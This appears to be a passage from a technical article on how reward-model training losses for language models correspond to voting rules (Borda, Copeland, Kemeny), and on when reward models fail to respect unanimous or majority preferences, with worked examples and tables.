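A test derived here identifies other losses that follow the Borda rule. Let f(d) be the loss on a label whose winner scores d above its loser. When an annotator switches from y to x, the total loss changes by f(d) − f(−d), where d = r(x) − r(y). If this change is proportional to d, the votes affect the total only through the Borda scores. The rest of the loss stays the same when two responses swap rewards, so the total is lower when the response with the higher Borda score gets the higher reward.

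The logistic loss passes because its difference is −d, and the squared loss also passes. The exponential loss e^(−d) fails, as does the hinge loss max(0, 1 − d), which stops penalising a label once the winner leads by 1. The table shows the effect on the five-annotator profile and on a second group, in which seven annotators rank A over B over C and three rank B over C over A. B is the Borda winner in the first group, and A is the Borda winner in the second, where it beats B by 14 points to 13. C's reward is 0 throughout, and the squared loss has a target of 1.

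| Loss | A and B, first group | First | A and B, second group | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.24 and 1.55 | B | 1.82 and 1.66 | A |
| Squared | 0.53 and 0.67 | B | 0.73 and 0.67 | A |
| Exponential | 0.63 and 0.85 | B | 0.86 and 0.88 | B |
| Hinge | 1 and 1 | Tie | 2 and 1 | A |

Under the exponential loss, a dissenting vote has more influence the more the rewards contradict it. In the second group, the three annotators who prefer C to A therefore lower A's reward enough for B to win. Under the hinge loss, the unanimous preference for B over C stops raising B's reward once B leads C by 1, so it can't lift B above A.

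All four losses respect unanimity if each response can take any reward and every annotator ranks every response. Suppose everyone prefers x to y but y has the higher reward. Swapping their rewards lowers the loss on that pair. It can't raise the loss on the other pairs, because x wins at least as many votes as y against every rival, so the original rewards were not optimal.

### Smooth losses for Copeland and Kemeny

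In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) try to choose the voting rule first and then build a loss for it. One of their targets is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the annotators' votes. Their soft Kemeny loss on a label is σ(−d/t), where d is the preferred option's reward minus the other's and t is a temperature. When t is small, the loss is close to 1 if the rewards contradict the label and close to 0 if they agree, so the total approaches a count of disagreements. They prove that as t shrinks, the ranking approaches the best one, by Kemeny's standard, that the model can represent.

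This method works on individual labels, so nobody has to find the majority on each pair first, as they would when merging labels by majority, which produces Copeland. It also approaches an attractive rule, Kemeny, which always puts a Condorcet winner first and respects unanimity when rewards are free. An and colleagues' table of properties lists Kemeny as satisfying the Condorcet criterion but able to reject a response that most annotators rank first. These entries contradict each other, because such a response beats every rival and is therefore the Condorcet winner.

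Their second loss, soft Copeland, is

−s(d) + (λ/2)·d²,

where s is an S-shaped function that rises from a negative limit to an equally large positive one, and λ sets a penalty on large gaps. The name promises more than the theorems deliver. One theorem takes a single pair and shows that the response with majority support gets the higher reward, which is also true of the logistic loss. Another defines a soft Copeland score from the model's own rewards and shows that it approaches the number of responses the model ranks below x minus the number it ranks above. That holds for any reward function, however the model learned it, and says nothing about how many rivals x beats among the annotators.

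Adding up the labels shows which rule the loss does approach. Opposite votes on a pair cancel, leaving the majority's margin multiplied by −s(r(x) − r(y)). As λ shrinks, the gaps grow and s flattens out at its two limits, so the total approaches a constant times

−Σ (margin of x over y) · sign(r(x) − r(y)), summed over pairs.

Minimising this is the same as minimising disagreements, so soft Copeland is a second way to get the Kemeny ranking. When λ is very large, the rewards stay close together, so s is nearly linear and the loss behaves like the squared loss, which follows Borda.

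The rules can produce different winners. Suppose three annotators rank Z, W, X, Y from best to worst, two rank X, Y, Z, W, and two rank W, X, Y, Z.

| Response | Rivals beaten (Copeland) | Votes won (Borda) | Place in the Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| X | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Kemeny ranks Z first even though Z beats only one rival, because Z's two losses were each by a single vote. This ranking has 14 disagreements, and the next-best has 15. Soft Copeland therefore elects Z under a weak penalty and X under a strong one.

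The experiments could not easily have revealed this. An and colleagues simulated populations with five, seven or nine responses and gave each response its own reward. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majority structure was stable, but such cases usually have a Condorcet winner, which Copeland and Kemeny both choose. Consistent with the theory, when they mixed groups with different utilities, soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner where one existed, while the logistic loss often missed it.

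The logistic loss also stayed far from the Kemeny ranking when the simulated preferences followed a single order of utilities, which is harder to explain. If a larger difference in utility always means a larger share of the vote, Borda and Kemeny rank responses identically, so sampling noise or incomplete training probably caused some of that distance.

Both new losses are also harder to train with. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, and a smooth loss doesn't remove that difficulty. With t = 0.1, if the model gives the rejected option a reward 1 higher than the preferred one, the slope is about 0.0005, compared with 0.73 for the logistic loss. A model that starts with a confident mistake may therefore never correct it. An and colleagues make no claim about whether training reaches the minimum.

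### When one function scores every response

So far, each response's reward could be set independently of the others. A reward model instead computes features of the text and combines them, usually as a weighted sum in its last layer. This limits the rankings it can produce. If three responses differ in only one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, a weighted sum can rank them in only two of the six possible orders.

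Ge and colleagues call this setting linear social choice. Each response is a list of feature values, each annotator ranks responses by a personal weighted sum, and the rule must output one weighted sum for everybody. Their main theorem covers any loss that can go below its value at a tie and is either strictly convex, or convex and never falling as the rejected response pulls further ahead. Every such loss, including all four in the table above, violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency on some profile, even when every annotator gives a complete ranking.

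Their proof uses three responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), each with a near-copy. A majority ranks the first above the second above the third, and the rest rank them in reverse. If the copies were exact, the Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest with a positive weight on the first feature and none on the second, whatever the size of the majority. The copy of the third response lies slightly to the left of the original and even more slightly above it. The minority prefers it because it is further left, and the majority because it is higher and they care a great deal about height. The fitted reward, which values only being further right, puts it below the original. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note a wrong parameter value in the published proof, which they say is correctable.)

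Hollender and Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, isolate the cause with one annotator and three responses. For example, the responses could be X at (1, 0), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (−0.01, 0.01), and the annotator's weights could be 0.5 and 1. The annotator's rewards are then 0.5 for X, 0.005 for Z and 0 for Y, so the ranking is X, Z, Y. Now suppose the model's two weights must form a vector of length 1.

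The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest, at 1.32, with weights of about 1.00 and 0.004. Z then scores −0.01 and ranks below Y, although the only annotator prefers Z to Y. Z ranks above Y only if the second feature has a larger weight than the first, and the loss is then at least 1.49. X is far from Y and Z, so a large first weight greatly reduces the loss on the two labels that involve X. Y and Z are so close together that getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the loss.

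Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on length as a budget that the distant comparisons use up. Real training may have no explicit limit, but disagreement between annotators still limits the weights. When some prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, a large reward gap in either direction raises the loss, so the weights can't grow large enough to put every unanimous pair in the right order.

The failure can occur only when there are more responses than the features can separate. Nasipuri and colleagues show that with d features, a weighted sum can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the responses' features line up in a special way. A few thousand features are more than enough for the handful of responses to one prompt, but the same weights must work for every prompt in the dataset, and InstructGPT's dataset had tens of thousands of prompts.

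### Richer functions and more even data

A more flexible function of the same features doesn't guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, even with only two features and three annotators. They place the responses so that only one polynomial of that degree produces the optimal rewards. They then split one response into two and move the second copy in a direction that every annotator likes but that lowers the polynomial's value.

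The unanimity result also holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, if the network's parameters have a suitable finite bound. It is conjectured to hold for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind language models, when the features feeding into them are frozen.

These theorems fix the size of the model first and then construct a dataset on which it fails, using more responses for larger models. For polynomials, the construction needs 8 responses at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. For networks, it needs 27 responses at a width of 2 and about 1.5 million at a width of 100, though smaller examples may exist. A developer with a fixed dataset can instead enlarge the model until it can give every response its own reward, provided that no two responses have identical features.

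Changing the data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear rewards and represent each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other in feature space. If the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, unanimity holds for a broad class of convex losses, as long as at least two annotators have different weights. Unanimity then holds even for pairs that nobody compared.

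The proof uses symmetry. When the data is evenly spread, an annotator's total loss depends only on the length of the model's weight vector and its angle to the annotator's own. If the model contradicts a unanimous preference, rotating its weight vector towards the direction everyone prefers reduces its angle to every annotator's vector, so the loss falls.

A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference in features by its length before computing the loss. In the example with one annotator, that alone changes the best weights to about 0.68 and 0.73, which puts Z above Y. Spreading the directions evenly is much harder with thousands of features, and may require new comparisons as well as new weights on old ones. Both conditions matter, since Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail when the directions are uniform but the lengths vary. Giving near-copies less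 weight also evens out the data, but it balances responses instead of directions.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails with perfectly even data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this axiom is desirable here. If 51 per cent of annotators share one set of weights and 49 per cent share another, the axiom requires the model to adopt the first set entirely. A shift of 2 points would require it to switch to the second. Many developers would prefer something in between.

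### Enforcing unanimity directly

For linear rewards, merging labels by majority vote fixes only one of the two failures. Ge and colleagues prove that it restores pairwise majority consistency whenever a weighted sum can produce the majority's ranking, but that no rule using only the direction of each majority can guarantee unanimity. When no weighted sum can produce the majority's ranking, the rule has to output a different one. In their proof, every ranking it could output reverses a pair that could have been unanimous, because the rule treats a 5 to 0 vote the same as a 3 to 2 vote.

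Kemeny has a similar weakness. When it is limited to rankings that a weighted sum can produce, the ranking with the fewest disagreements can reverse a preference that every voter shares. The soft Kemeny loss approaches this restricted rule, so its guarantee of respecting unanimous preferences also depends on rewards that can be set freely.

Ge and colleagues propose leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, a rule that fills the collective ranking from the top instead of minimising a loss. Each place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some weighted sum can put there without changing the places already filled or reversing a preference that all annotators share. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if most annotators do, and keeps a winner first if an annotator moves it up their ballot.

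Ranking 2,000 responses with this rule could take about two million checks on whether a response can take a given place, and each check requires solving a set of linear inequalities. The rule also requires knowing which response the majority prefers in each pair and whether that preference is unanimous, so one label per pair is not enough. When two separate groups agree on a ranking, pooling their votes can change it, as it can under ordinary Copeland. The rule also assumes that a weighted sum can reproduce each annotator's ranking. If that is false, there may be no weighted sum that respects every unanimous pair, in which case the rule returns nothing.

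Nasipuri and colleagues avoid that last problem by allowing each response its own small correction, added to its weighted sum. Their method searches for small corrections that satisfy the axioms, and penalises weights that would reverse many pairs if the corrections were removed. It solves one large problem instead of millions of small ones and always returns an answer. However, new responses have no corrections, so a deployed model has to rely on the weighted sum alone, and the guarantee no longer holds.

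The researchers tested the weighted sum on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements on political questions for groups to consider. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. They combined 500 groups at a time and described each statement with 768 features from a frozen language model.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
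| Bradley–Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

With free rewards, the Bradley–Terry loss would have reversed no unanimous pairs, so the 2.24 per cent comes from sharing one set of weights, or from stopping before the minimum. Some of the majority reversals would have happened anyway, because Borda can overrule a majority. The second row shows that a single set of weights could have satisfied nearly all these preferences, so the features alone can't explain the failures. But the researchers counted reversals among the same comparisons they had used for fitting, and 768 weights can fit a lot of accidental detail in 2,000 statements. The table doesn't show which method would do better on new statements.

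### What do richer features buy?

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's excess loss into two parts that always add up to the total. Excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every vote share exactly. The embedding loss arises when responses that annotators treat differently have the same features. The agreement cost arises when the vote shares that remain visible in the features don't fit any set of rewards.

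The example is a cycle like the earlier one, in which each of three responses beats the next by 2 to 1 and the best rewards are equal. If the features distinguish all three responses, the excess loss is 0.057 per pair, all of it agreement cost. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the vote shares average to one half and no longer show a cycle. The excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is now embedding loss, so better features change the cause of the error here without reducing it.

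Dong and colleagues argue that richer features can even make the total worse. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and simulated preferences, adding features lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. If the richer features included the earlier ones, the total for a perfectly fitted reward could not rise on the same data, because it could leave the new features unused. The rise therefore probably reflects imperfect fitting or limits on the rewards they considered.

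Richer features can remove the failures that come from forcing responses to share weights, but not those that come from the voting rule. As a model becomes flexible enough to give each response its own reward, its ranking under the logistic loss converges to the Borda ranking. In the five-annotator profile, even a model of unlimited size would therefore put B ahead of A.

### Large networks that train their own features

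The theorems of Ge and colleagues and of Hollender and Kraiczy assume fixed features. Developers usually train the whole network, which can move the features of two similar responses further apart. If the last layer minimizes the loss on the final features, the linear theorem still applies to that layer, but training may have changed the arrangement of responses that the proof relies on.

Dong and colleagues warn that training features and rewards together isn't guaranteed to find a good balance. Their result is about a repeated process in which each round also shifts the data towards responses with high rewards. The process can settle only when every remaining response has the same reward. Ordinary training uses a fixed dataset, so the warning applies mainly to developers who keep collecting new responses from the model they are tuning.

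The constructed failures are also small. In the example with one annotator, Z's reward is only 0.01 below Y's, which DPO with β = 0.1 would turn into a change of about 10 per cent in the odds. The proofs rely on near-copies, which get similar rewards. The small gap is reassuring when two responses differ by a comma, but less so when they differ by a "not" or a misplaced decimal point in a dose, because everyone may care a great deal about a difference that barely changes the features.

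Prediction error probably causes more unanimity failures on responses outside the training data than any of these constructions do. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 disagreed with annotators about a fifth of the time even on the clearest pairs in its data, though each label was a single verdict, not a unanimous vote.

How much a violation matters depends on who the voters are. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that large groups of people are rarely unanimous, so the axiom seldom applies to them. They have in mind systems trained on a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with each principle acting as a voter. Two or three principles will often favor the same response, and a violation then means rewarding a response that is less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.

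None of these papers measures how often a fully trained reward model reverses a unanimous vote. Researchers could test this with MultiPref, a dataset that keeps each annotator's labels separate. They could train a model on part of it and count the unanimous pairs the model ranks backwards, both in the training data and in the held-out data.
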